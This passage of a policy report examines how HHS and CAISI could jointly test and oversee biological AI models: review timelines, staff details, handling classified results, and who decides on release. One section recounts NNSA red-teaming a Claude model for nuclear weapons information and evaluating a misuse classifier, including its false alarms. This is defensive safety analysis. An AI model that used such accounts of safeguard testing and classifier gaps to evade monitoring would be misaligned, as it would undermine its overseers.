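| Resolving disagreement | Days 21–25 | Days 21–25 | Days 28–30 | Days 28–32 |
| Developer's reply | Days 26–30 | Days 26–30 | None | Days 33–37 |

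Cutting the testing is the most dangerous choice, because the review would still look complete. The evaluators would have 5 days instead of 12, or three working days instead of eight if day 1 were a Monday. They would probably keep the quick automated tasks and drop those that needed a virologist's help. HHS might then be reassured by a result that only reflected a lack of time.

If the agencies cut the final stages instead, they would have three days to resolve a disagreement and the developer would have no chance to reply. The developer knows the model best and may be the only one to notice that the evaluators had set it up wrongly, so its reply would be useful even if it had caused the delay and losing the reply seemed fair.

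Moving the deadline to day 37 is usually best. The agreement could do this automatically by setting the deadline 27 days after the model starts running on the evaluators' computers. A developer who wanted a quick answer would then have a reason to deliver the model promptly. If the government had caused the delay, say because its secure server wasn't ready, the agencies would have to ask the developer for another week. If the developer refused, the agencies should mark the test as incomplete.

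The five days for disagreement would provide some slack. If HHS and CAISI agreed immediately, they could finish an on-time review in 25 days and a delayed one in 32. They shouldn't count on this, though, since a rushed or awkward test is more likely to cause a disagreement.

The select agent programme's record suggests that even the original schedule is ambitious. The programme aims to send laboratories their inspection reports within 30 business days, or about six weeks. In 2016 the CDC's reports took between 4 and 224 business days, and about 27% missed the target, partly because inspectors had too much work. One laboratory told GAO that it had lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve a change to its registration. The CDC office later improved, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *2019 SA Grams* (2019) described the office's timeliness as high even though it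 was issuing more reports.

A five-day hazard assessment is possible if HHS has prepared, because interpreting one set of test results is a smaller job than inspecting a laboratory. CAISI could also ask the developer for a small trial version of the model before day 1 to find out whether it would run.

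## How could the agencies share staff?

A five-day hazard assessment would be easier to finish if the biologists and AI evaluators already worked together. Federal agencies usually borrow each other's staff through a detail, in which an employee works at the borrowing agency but remains an employee of the home agency. HHS and CAISI have not announced any staff exchange for reviewing biological models.

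### Who pays for a detailee?

An agency that borrows staff normally has to reimburse the lender, because Congress gives each agency money for particular purposes. An agency that lends staff for free spends that money on another agency's purposes, and the borrower gets more help than Congress funded. GAO applied this rule to HHS in a 1985 decision about employees whom one HHS office had lent to other HHS offices without charge.

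The rule has exceptions. An agency can lend staff for free if the work is so close to its own that the loan helps it do what Congress funded it to do, or if the loan is too small to affect its budget noticeably. Congress can also authorise free loans by law.

ASPR could probably use the exception for related work, because testing whether an AI model helps people make pathogens is part of preparing for biological threats. This argument would be weaker if CAISI assigned ASPR's biologist to cybersecurity testing for half a year, so the agreement should limit the job to biology.

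If no exception applied, CAISI could pay HHS under the Economy Act. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical post at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 plus benefits and overheads. Two detailees at that price would take 7% of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. IFP lists free staff details as one stopgap for CAISI, but doubts that such stopgaps could staff even a minimal version of the centre.

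HHS and Commerce would set in their own agreement how long a staff loan (a "detail") between them lasts. The often-quoted 120-day limit comes from the law on details within a single department, and the department's head can renew those.

CAISI could also borrow biologists from within NIST, which would take far less paperwork than borrowing them from HHS. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 150 positions in biotechnology and biomanufacturing, funded from the same account as NIST's AI work. These scientists could help check a protein model's predictions against measurements, but CAISI would still need HHS for the hazard assessment.

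### Borrowing from universities and laboratories

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies exchange staff with universities, state and local governments, some non-profits and federally funded research centres, which include nearly all the national laboratories. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. The two sides negotiate who pays, so a university might cover part of a virologist's salary while she works at CAISI.

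A university must have employed someone in a regular post for at least 90 days before lending them to an agency. This rule prevents an agency from asking a university to hire someone just to lend them out. Companies aren't eligible, so neither Google DeepMind nor Signature Science could lend staff this way. A non-profit such as the Arc Institute would have to show that providing research or similar services to governments or universities is one of its main functions.

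Federal conflict-of-interest law would cover the virologist during her assignment. She would still be the university's employee, so she generally couldn't work on a review that affected its finances, such as a review of a model it planned to license. That could be a problem because a handful of universities develop many of the models and educate most of the people who understand them.

CAISI already welcomes outside help. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, lists guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits alongside ordinary federal jobs. CAISI is seeking biosecurity experts and computational and structural biologists, and gives biomolecular prediction and design as an example of what it wants to evaluate.

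### How many experts would forty reviews need?

Suppose the agencies review 40 models a year and each review takes 15 days of expert work, for a total of 600 days. If one person works 220 days a year, the agencies need about 2.7 people. These inputs are invented, and the answer is too low.

The experts aren't interchangeable. Suppose each review needs six days from a virologist, six from an AI evaluator and three from someone who knows the available vaccines and drugs. Forty reviews a year would take 240, 240 and 120 days, or about 1.1, 1.1 and 0.5 full-time people. A single virologist would be slightly overworked, and every review would stop when she was ill or on holiday. With two people in each role, the team would have six members, more than twice the original estimate.

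Clearances reduce the number of people available for classified work. If a biologist on a one-year detail waited six months for access to classified material, she could do only 110 days of classified work instead of 220. The agencies would need two detailees a year to fill one post, unless they chose people who already had the right clearance.

The biggest problem is that developers don't submit models at regular intervals. In the 30-day schedule described earlier, testing and hazard assessment run from day 4 to day 20, which is 12 working days if day 1 is a Monday. Three people can supply 36 expert days in that time, enough for two reviews. If five developers submitted models in the same week, the reviews would take 75 expert days, and the agencies would need at least seven people to finish on time.

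Such overlaps would be common. At 40 models a year, an average of about 1.9 (40 × 17 ÷ 365) would be between day 4 and day 20 at any moment. If the models arrived at random, a team of three would have too many (three or more) in that stage about 29% of the time. Releases probably cluster more than random arrivals would, because developers watch each other and many publish before the same conferences.

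A team of seven would cost about $2.5 million a year at IFP's figure, a quarter of CAISI's appropriation, and would be idle for part of the year. A cheaper plan is a core of three or four people and a list of others who have agreed to drop their normal work for two weeks when CAISI calls. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, recommends a similar part-time "Tech Force Reserve" for government technology work.

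### Who has people to spare?

CAISI has very few staff. It received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million in 2026. At $350,000 per person, that would pay for at most 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. There seems to be no official headcount, but NIST's budget submission lists 93 positions for all of its AI work in 2026, of which CAISI is only a part.

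The administration has asked Congress for $16 million to add 34 AI positions at NIST in 2027. IFP describes the money as an expansion of CAISI to $27 million. The same request would cut NIST's biotechnology programme by $20.4 million, or about 35%, but keep its 150 positions, so those scientists might be available to CAISI but lack money for experiments. Representative Obernolte's bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though he told the hearing that CAISI would eventually need about $100 million.

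More money may not bring in the right people. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the same hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST has advertised a CAISI post evaluating biological AI models, including protein-design tools, under a special hiring authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The advertisement is good evidence that CAISI wants to test such models itself, but it doesn't show that anyone was hired.

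The America First Policy Institute says pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell their shares hinder recruitment. A detail, or temporary assignment to another agency, avoids many of these problems because a biologist on detail already works for the government and keeps her salary. She may also have a security clearance, which matters for some of the work. NIST listed access to some of the government's most restricted intelligence for a post on CAISI's chemical and biological team, whose duties included coordinating with other agencies.

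CAISI's leadership changes would make staff loans harder to arrange. Transformer reported that the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post attributed the decision to Burns's earlier job at Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned about three months later, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in charge of CAISI as well.

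CAISI may also be losing senior staff to the White House. In October, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there to work under Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. HHS should therefore get NIST's signature on any staffing agreement, since a promise from CAISI's director might lapse if the director leaves.

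HHS is far larger but has been shrinking. In March 2025 it announced plans to cut its full-time staff from about 82,000 to 62,000, including about 1,200 jobs at NIH. It is uncertain how many specialists in risky pathogen research remain at ASPR or in NIH's policy office. If either has only two or three, lending one for a year would be a serious loss.

### Where should the team work?

HHS could send biologists to CAISI, CAISI could send evaluators to HHS, or both could send people to a national laboratory. The table compares these options under the general rules for federal staff.

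| | HHS biologists at CAISI | AI evaluators at HHS | Mixed team at a laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who directs the work? | A CAISI manager | An ASPR or NIH manager | A team leader named in the agreement |
| Who writes the appraisal? | HHS, with comments from CAISI | NIST, with comments from HHS | Each person's own employer |
| Whose conflict rules apply? | Federal law and, after 30 days, Commerce's extra rules | Federal law and, after 30 days, HHS's extra rules | Federal law and home-agency rules for federal staff; the operating contract for laboratory staff |
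| What does the home agency lose? | Pathogen expertise, perhaps during an outbreak | Evaluators who are hard to replace | Staff from both agencies, and daily control over them |

Sending biologists to CAISI is the easiest design to start with, because CAISI has the models to test and the agreements with developers. A virologist there could read a model's full answers and notice that a task was badly designed while there was still time to fix it. If an outbreak began, ASPR would want her back immediately. The staffing agreement should let ASPR recall her, and CAISI should know in advance who could fill in for her.

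She also shouldn't judge the hazard for HHS. Her daily work would depend on a CAISI manager, and CAISI depends on developers for access, so her judgement would lose some of the independence that makes HHS's opinion worth having. She could help design the test and explain the results to her colleagues at ASPR, who would then write the hazard assessment.

The conflict-of-interest rules also have a gap. A criminal law bars all federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. Some agencies add stricter rules, and a detailee normally switches to the borrowing agency's rules once a detail lasts more than 30 days. NIH limits the shares that some of its staff may own in drug and biotechnology companies. A scientist detailed from NIH to CAISI might no longer have to follow those limits while reviewing models that such companies make or use. HHS could make continued compliance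 a condition of the detail.

An AI evaluator at HHS would be most useful for interpreting test results. He could warn ASPR that a low score might reflect poor testing, and run quick checks on public models like Evo 2. But developers lend their unreleased models to CAISI, so he might lose access to them when he moved, unless the agreements allowed for it. CAISI would also give up one of at most a few dozen staff for a job that might fill only part of his week. A loan of one or two days a week would make more sense.

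A team based at a laboratory would have the best facilities, and a change of director at CAISI would disrupt it less. HHS and NIST could send federal employees there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, with an agreement on who supervises them. Most laboratory staff are contractors, who can't make decisions reserved for the government, so a federal official would still have to sign the hazard assessment. After a year or two away, ASPR's biologists might also know less about the current state of the stockpile.

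The laboratory design is probably worth its fixed costs only if the agencies expect dozens of reviews a year. If they expect fewer, HHS could send one or two biologists to CAISI and keep a list of reserve staff at ASPR, NIH and the laboratories. This would cost little. Before committing to a permanent team, the agencies would also learn how many models they had to review.

### Would the expertise last?

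There is little evidence that temporary staff leave lasting expertise behind. The best-known user of such staff is the National Science Foundation, which fills many of its programme posts with scientists on loan from universities. The foundation had used these loans for decades without fully evaluating what they achieved, and GAO recommended in 2018 that it do so.

Training also takes up a larger share of a short loan. A biologist who needs three months to learn how CAISI tests models would spend a quarter of a one-year detail learning, but only an eighth of a two-year one. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which would have the same drawback. The Associated Press reported that CAISI had already lost staff, so few experienced colleagues might be left to teach a newcomer.

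A joint review would suffer less from this turnover than most projects, because HHS needs people who can read an AI evaluation. A biologist who returned to ASPR after two years at CAISI would be well suited to writing hazard assessments. CAISI could keep some of her knowledge by having her successor start a month before she left and by asking her to record why she chose each test. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also offers some protection, because it requires federal employees who go to a laboratory or university under it to agree to work for the government afterwards for as long as the assignment lasted. For a detail between HHS and CAISI, the agencies would have to write a similar promise into the agreement.

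## How would classified results be handled?

A biologist on loan to CAISI might need a security clearance to test a model that anyone can buy, because the test can produce secrets. For example, evaluators might ask about an unusual production method because intelligence suggests that a hostile group is trying it. If the group saw the question, it would learn what the United States knew. The model's answer could also be dangerous if it solved a problem that had been holding the group back.

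A model's answer can be sensitive even when every fact in it comes from a published paper. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the general rules on classified information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts don't. That could easily happen with a language model, since much of its value to a novice comes from gathering and organizing scattered facts.

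### Nuclear secrets and biological ones

Nuclear weapons data has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers "Restricted Data", including all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), people must treat new information that fits the definition as classified until the Energy Department decides whether it should be. This is why people call such data "born secret". Only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private person produced without government help, and they must do so in writing and with a public notice.

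No similar law covers pathogens, and the nuclear regulations themselves presume that basic biology and medicine are unclassified. Biological information becomes classified only when an official decides that it should be. Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions, and it still appears to be in force, since the nuclear regulations cited it as part of their legal basis in July 2026. The conditions are that:

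- the official has the authority to classify information
- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government
- the information falls into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction or scientific matters relating to national security
- the official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause

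An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified. Basic scientific research also stays unclassified unless it is clearly related to national security. A university paper on using a model to predict how viruses escape immunity would probably qualify for this protection, but a government test of whether the same model could help defeat a stockpiled vaccine probably wouldn't.

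The second condition limits what classification can achieve. If CAISI runs a model on government computers, the government can classify the answers because it produced them, but the order normally doesn't cover answers the developer's staff get by asking the same model the same questions at their office. It normally doesn't cover the developer's weights either, although lawyers could argue about whether a copy on a government server is under government control. Officials could therefore classify an alarming finding and still have no power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

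### Who could classify a biological result?

The order has three levels of classification: Confidential for information whose disclosure could damage national security, Secret where the damage could be serious, and Top Secret where it could be exceptionally grave. Under a companion order, *Original Classification Authority* (Federal Register, 2010), the Energy Secretary can classify information as Top Secret, but the HHS and Commerce secretaries can classify it only up to Secret. The Department of Commerce's *Classification, Declassification, and Public Availability of National Security Information* (2001, last amended 2020) confirms that no Commerce official can classify information as Top Secret.

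A workable method for making a pandemic virus could presumably do exceptionally grave damage, but neither HHS nor Commerce could classify it at that level. Either secretary could ask for more authority. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the request would go to the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, and then to the president. It would be easier to pass the rare extreme result to the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretaries already have the authority.

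CAISI's evaluators would probably have no authority to classify results themselves. If they thought a result needed classifying, they would have to protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to an agency with classification authority and an interest in the subject. That agency would have 30 days to decide. In the 30-day review described earlier, testing ends on day 15. If CAISI sent a result that day and the agency took the full 30 days, the decision would come on day 45, 15 days after the developer was due an answer.

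HHS has little practice at deciding whether to classify new information. HHS (2012) reported that it had originally classified only about 30 documents since December 2001. It originally classified one more in fiscal year 2015, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *HHS Has Made Progress in Properly Classifying Documents* (2016). That year, its staff derivatively classified 3,578 documents, meaning they reused already classified information and carried over its markings. Staff don't need classification authority to do this.

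Many results of a joint review would probably fall under derivative classification. If a national laboratory wrote a test question from a Secret intelligence report, anyone who summarised the question would have to mark the summary Secret as well. A harmless-looking question that produced an unexpectedly dangerous answer would be harder to handle, because an official would have to make a new decision about whether to classify the answer.

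The agencies could make most of these decisions in advance by writing a classification guide, which lists what kinds of information staff must classify and at what level. In 2012 HHS had one guide, which covered the Food and Drug Administration's assessments of possible attacks on food, and only one expert used it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* lists a later HHS review, so the department may have more guides now. A guide for model tests might make overall scores unclassified but keep certain questions Secret. Evaluators could then mark most results on the day they got them.

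### Following one result

Suppose a small company lends CAISI a language model that can operate protein-design software, and nobody at the company has a security clearance. CAISI's agreements with the largest developers already allow classified testing, but this company has never done any. CAISI arranges for a national laboratory to run the classified part of the test.

The laboratory needs a secure room and computers approved for classified work. It also needs its own copy of the model, because questions sent to the company's servers would reach people who aren't allowed to see them. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), President Trump set up a new framework in June 2026 for securing systems that handle classified information, including those at civilian agencies. The framework gives the National Security Agency a central role,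 so HHS and CAISI might need to meet its requirements before exchanging results electronically.

The company will probably worry most about its trade secrets. A federal employee who reveals them without legal authority commits a crime, whether or not the information is classified. The June 2026 White House order on advanced AI also calls for protections against leaks and misuse by insiders, but only for the cyber-capable models it covers.

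The laboratory then sends the results to a virologist at ASPR. To read them, she must have a clearance, which is an official decision that she is eligible to see classified information. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for her work. A colleague with the same clearance who isn't working on the review has no right to read the results.

Agencies can normally share classified information with each other as long as the readers qualify. They need permission from the agency that produced the information only if that agency has marked it as requiring permission. If a question was based on an intelligence agency's report marked this way, the virologist might see the model's score but not the question. She would struggle to judge the hazard from the score alone, so the laboratory should get permission before it uses the report.

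Suppose the virologist finds that one answer would help a skilled person past a serious obstacle, and HHS decides to classify that answer as Secret. In 2019, the head of HHS's Office of National Security had delegated authority to make such decisions (HHS, 2019). The official must give a reason for classifying the answer and a date for declassifying it, normally within 10 years but up to 25. The model might be obsolete within two years, but the method in its answer could still work, so the date should depend on the method.

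The company now needs information it can use. Under Executive Order 13526, staff should put classified material in a separate addendum where practicable, or write a version that more people can read. The table illustrates one way to divide this result.

| Part of the result | Likely status | Who could read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions based on intelligence | Secret or Top Secret | Cleared staff who need them |
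| The dangerous answer | Secret | Cleared staff who need it |
| The company's weights and training methods | Trade secret | Staff named in the agreement with the company |
| Advice on which safeguards to strengthen | Controlled unclassified information | The company, under agreed limits |
| The overall finding and the agencies' confidence in it | Unclassified | The company, and the public if the agencies publish it |

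Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Agencies can share it with people who have no clearance, so the category suits advice that a company needs but that shouldn't be public.

The company might learn from the summary that its model, with refusals removed, gave substantial help with one stage of modifying a virus in nine of ten attempts, and that the public version still did so in three of ten. The company could strengthen the refusals and ask for another test. Retraining the model would be harder, because the company wouldn't know which papers or sequences the model had learned the method from.

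The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a similar approach. Starting in 2002, it studied how terrorists might contaminate food, and HHS classified the reports as Secret because parts described serious weaknesses. The FDA still used the findings to advise food companies on improving production and delivery. Food companies could presumably act on the advice without reading the secret parts, and an AI company could do the same if the advice were specific enough.

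To write such advice, officials need to know which paragraphs of a report are classified, and HHS's record on this is mixed. The department's inspector general found in 2013 that seven documents lacked the required paragraph-by-paragraph markings. The responsible office reported twice that it had fixed them, but three still lacked the markings when inspectors checked in 2016. The only document that HHS originally classified in the 2015 fiscal year didn't include the reason for classifying it. These findings are old, but a small office that rarely makes such decisions could easily repeat the mistakes under a tight deadline.

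### What the nuclear tests offer biology

The Energy Department has already used classified knowledge to test a commercial AI model and given the developer information it could use. In April 2024, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Experts tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

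After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic says it used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, and now runs the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic.

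Anthropic and NNSA then had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

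Those percentages imply that roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones if there were 300 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors on 80 of them. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some ordinary conversations about the news when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified them as harmless.

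False alarms would be a bigger problem in biology, because students, doctors and patients ask about viruses all the time. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would flag 20,000 in every million, and an outbreak would prompt many more conversations about the virus. HHS would need to help test the classifier on ordinary medical questions as well as dangerous ones.

NNSA's method of sharing should transfer well to biology. HHS and a national laboratory could turn secret knowledge about biological threats into general warning signs, and check a developer's safeguards with artificial prompts. But NNSA could decide by itself what to share because it already had the weapons knowledge and close ties to the laboratories. In biology, HHS, CAISI, the Energy Department and an intelligence agency might all have to agree on which warning signs to share.

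A classifier also works only where the developer can see what users do. A company that offers a protein model through its website could screen the sequences users submit, although it would need a different kind of classifier. Once people have downloaded a model like Evo 2, the developer can't screen how they use it, so the agencies would have to give their advice before release.

### Who could check a secret finding?

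A university group would be in a weaker position than Anthropic. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which would exclude many of the researchers who build biological models, and few biology departments have a secure room. If the agencies told the group only that its model was "concerning", the group couldn't tell whether the evaluators had set the model up properly or confused it with a later version.

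Executive Order 13526 has a procedure for challenging a classification. Officials must protect challengers from retaliation and offer them a review by an impartial person or panel. But only people with authorised access to the information can use the procedure, so the university group couldn't. The group would need a separate right to appeal the finding itself.

Scientists outside government would lose the chance to find mistakes in classified results. Anyone can read the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, notice that few participants in either group finished, and argue about what the result means. If the government had run the same trial in secret, only a few officials could debate it, and all of them might have helped design it. Officials aren't allowed to classify information to hide an error or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they had done so.

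Too much secrecy can also keep results from other officials. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted the 9/11 Commission's conclusion that over-classification and poor information sharing contributed to the government's failure to prevent the 2001 attacks. A state health department planning for an outbreak, for example, might have no staff cleared to read a warning about a model. An agency head can disclose classified information to people without clearances to respond to an imminent threat to life. This exception would help after an attack had begun, but it would be hard to call a model's planned release an imminent threat.

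One remedy is a standing panel of outside biologists, AI researchers and statisticians who already have clearances. They could read the questions, rescore a sample of the answers without knowing the official scores, and publish whether they agreed with the finding. The agencies would have to recruit them well in advance, since a clearance could take longer than the review. Panel members would have to be careful about what they said in public afterwards. If the government recruited most of the leading specialists, few would remain who could criticise its conclusions freely.

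Summaries that state a confidence level would help developers more directly. "High confidence" could mean that the result held up in repeated tests and the panel agreed, while "low confidence" could mean that evaluators had only a few days or saw the result once. The summary should also give the model version, settings and comparison group, which usually would not need to be secret. With these details, a university group could at least repeat the unclassified part of the test and report any mistakes.

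The agencies could also keep most of the test unclassified. If only 20 of 200 questions depended on classified intelligence, CAISI could run the other 180 on ordinary computers and share the methods with outside reviewers. HHS would still have to interpret the classified score cautiously, because 20 questions is a small sample. A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would score 75% or more on 20 questions about one time in eight, so a higher score on the classified part wouldn't by itself show that the model was unusually good at what the intelligence agencies feared.

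## Who would answer for the decision?

If someone misused a biological model after HHS and CAISI had reviewed it, Congress would want to know who had made the mistake. CAISI might have run a poor test, HHS might have misjudged the virus, or both agencies might have been right and the developer released the model anyway. An agreement that made the agencies "jointly responsible" for everything would make it hard to tell these failures apart.

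### Four kinds of responsibility

CAISI would be responsible for the test, including choosing tasks that measure the right ability and telling HHS about any weaknesses in the results. HHS would be responsible for the hazard assessment. Someone would also have to answer for the decision to release the model and for any harm that followed.

The release decision depends on a model's benefits as well as its capability and hazard, because a model that could help an attacker may also help vaccine designers. Under HHS's 2017 framework for research on enhanced pathogens, reviewers weigh an experiment's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer method would work as well. An agency with the power to block a model would have to do the same, but it would learn little about the benefits from CAISI's test scores.

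For now the developer decides whether to release the model, because testing is voluntary and a release needs no licence. It would be unfair to blame either agency for a release it had no power to prevent. But both would be responsible for what they told the university, and for making clear that a review isn't an approval.

It is harder to hold anyone responsible for harm, since several people may change a model between its release and its misuse. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which some of them trained Evo 2 further on the human viruses missing from its original data. The retrained model was better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. If a criminal used such a version, the Arc Institute could blame the people who had retrained it, and they could blame whoever had supplied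 the data. State courts would probably have to decide who was responsible, with few precedents. Victims would struggle to sue the government, because federal law generally bars damages claims over officials' policy judgements.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require developers to watch for misuse after release and report incidents. If a government review counted towards the liability protection they also propose, companies would probably press CAISI and HHS hard over the wording of their findings.

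### Four ways to decide

The government could take responsibility for releases only if Congress gave it the power to stop or restrict them. Congress could give that power to one lead agency that consults the other, to two agencies that must agree, to a committee, or to the White House. A hypothetical case shows how differently these designs would work.

Suppose CAISI tests the university's immune-escape model and finds that it picks the more evasive of two viral variants 56% of the time, compared with 52% for existing software. CAISI calls the capability weak, but HHS calls the hazard grave because the virus spreads easily and manufacturers would need six months to update the vaccine. Both could be right, since a small rise in an attacker's chance of success can matter a great deal if success would cause a pandemic. More testing therefore might not settle what to do.

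*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012), the standard account of such arrangements, describes consultation of varying strength. A law may allow one agency to ask for another's opinion, or it may require the agency to ask, to publish a reply, or to follow the advice unless it has a legal reason not to. The strongest form is concurrence, where one agency can't act until another agrees.

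If CAISI led and only had to consult HHS, it could note HHS's concern, point to the weak score and clear the model without making the objection public. Pesticide law has a stronger rule, which already involves HHS. Before EPA issues certain pesticide regulations, it must ask HHS and the Agriculture Department for their views. If they reply in writing within 30 days, EPA must publish their comments along with its response. Under a rule like this, CAISI could still clear the model, but it would have to explain why publicly.

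Hydropower law goes further by requiring the commission that licenses dams to adopt certain other agencies' recommendations unless they conflict with its legal duties. The commission must publish findings to support any refusal. Under a similar rule, CAISI would probably have to restrict the model, since a low score isn't a legal conflict. One agency would still make the decision and answer for it.

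If both agencies had to concur, HHS could keep the model off the market by itself. The main attraction of this design is that CAISI couldn't disregard HHS's warning. But nobody would have a duty to resolve a disagreement between the agencies, and the university might not know whom to persuade. Freeman and Rossi also warn that when each agency has a veto, an interest group may need to win over only one of them to disable the whole scheme. Agencies that share a job may also neglect it because each can blame the other when it goes wrong.

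Permitting for power lines across federal land shows how slow multiple approvals can be. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006 to coordinate their permits, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. The agencies signed a new agreement in 2009 that named lead agencies, set deadlines and created a single record for each project. HHS and CAISI would need at least a lead agency, deadlines and a single record for each model if both had to approve it.

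The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. It has nine Cabinet-level members and two nonvoting members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020). The Treasury chairs it, and Commerce and Energy are members. HHS is not, although the president can add others. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Treasury and a second lead agency review each deal for up to 45 days, using an intelligence assessment of the threat. Commerce could chair an equivalent committee for AI, with HHS as the second lead agency for biological models.

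If a deal still looks dangerous, CFIUS investigates for another 45 days, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. It can negotiate conditions with the companies, and one agency then checks that they comply. If negotiation fails, CFIUS can recommend that the president block the deal, and he has 15 days to act. The whole process can take 105 days, or 120 with the extension. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, presidents have prohibited only 11 deals.

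Such a committee would probably offer the university a compromise, such as letting researchers query the model through a website while keeping the weights private and having HHS check who used it. The result could be sensible, but the public might never learn how the committee reached it. McCusker (2025) criticises CFIUS for acting largely in secret, without strong judicial review or a duty to explain its actions. A committee that reviewed university research in the same way would meet even stronger objections, because scientists expect to see the reasons for a decision and argue with them.

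A White House decision would be the quickest way to settle the case, and voters would know whom to blame. Freeman and Rossi think that the president is uniquely well placed to make agencies cooperate, and that existing legal and political checks are enough to contain him. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, worries instead that Congress may blur the agencies' accountability to the president when it writes coordination into law. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a reason to be more cautious than Freeman and Rossi. If a struggle among presidential advisers mainly determined that outcome, as Transformer reported, the advisers might also pay little attention to a 56% score or a six-month vaccine delay.

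The table summarises the likely results for the university's model.

| Design | Likely result | Who answers for it? | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI leads and consults HHS | CAISI clears the model | CAISI | It ignores good advice |
| Both agencies must agree | The model stays unreleased | Both, so possibly neither | Stalemate |
| Committee with a chair | Release with conditions | The chair, or the president if the committee can't settle it | Bargaining in secret |
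| White House | Depends on the president and his advisers | The president | Politics outweighs biology |

Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, describes a permanent choice between lumping decisions on different issues together and splitting them up. A joint review splits the expert judgements for good reasons, but someone still has to combine them. Concurrence is the only one of the four designs that doesn't assign anyone to do this.

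### Would two approvals be safer than one?

Requiring two approvals can catch more dangerous models, but it can also hold up more safe ones. Suppose each agency misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, both agencies would miss only 4% of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2). But only 81% of safe models would pass both reviews (0.9 × 0.9), and the other 19% would be held up.

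Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose 20 in 1,000 are. A single agency would miss 4 of the 20 and hold up 98 of the 980 safe models. Two independent agencies would miss 0.8 on average and hold up about 186. Adding the second agency would therefore catch 3.2 more dangerous models but delay 88 more safe ones, or roughly 28 for each additional dangerous model caught. That could be worthwhile if catching a dangerous model prevented a pandemic and a delay lasted a month.

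The results are very different if the agencies must agree before they can *restrict* a model. Either agency could then block the other's objection, so a dangerous model would be released unless both spotted it. They would miss 1 − 0.8² = 36% of dangerous models and wrongly hold up only 1% of safe ones. A law that required only "concurrence" would be dangerously vague unless it specified whether developers needed both agencies' permission or the government needed both agencies' objections. In the university's case, the model would be released only under the second reading.

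HHS and CAISI also wouldn't make independent mistakes, because HHS would rely on CAISI's tests. Suppose the test fails to bring out the dangerous ability in 15% of dangerous models. Neither agency then sees a problem. For each agency to miss 20% overall, as before, each must also overlook about 5.9% of the models that the test did catch:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 ≈ 0.20

The chance that both miss a dangerous model is then:

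0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153

The second approval now cuts the misses from 20% to about 15%, instead of to 4%.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 20 | Safe models held up, of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agency decides | 4 | 98 |
| Either can stop a release, independent mistakes | 0.8 | 186 |
| Either can stop a release, shared test | 3.1 | 186 |
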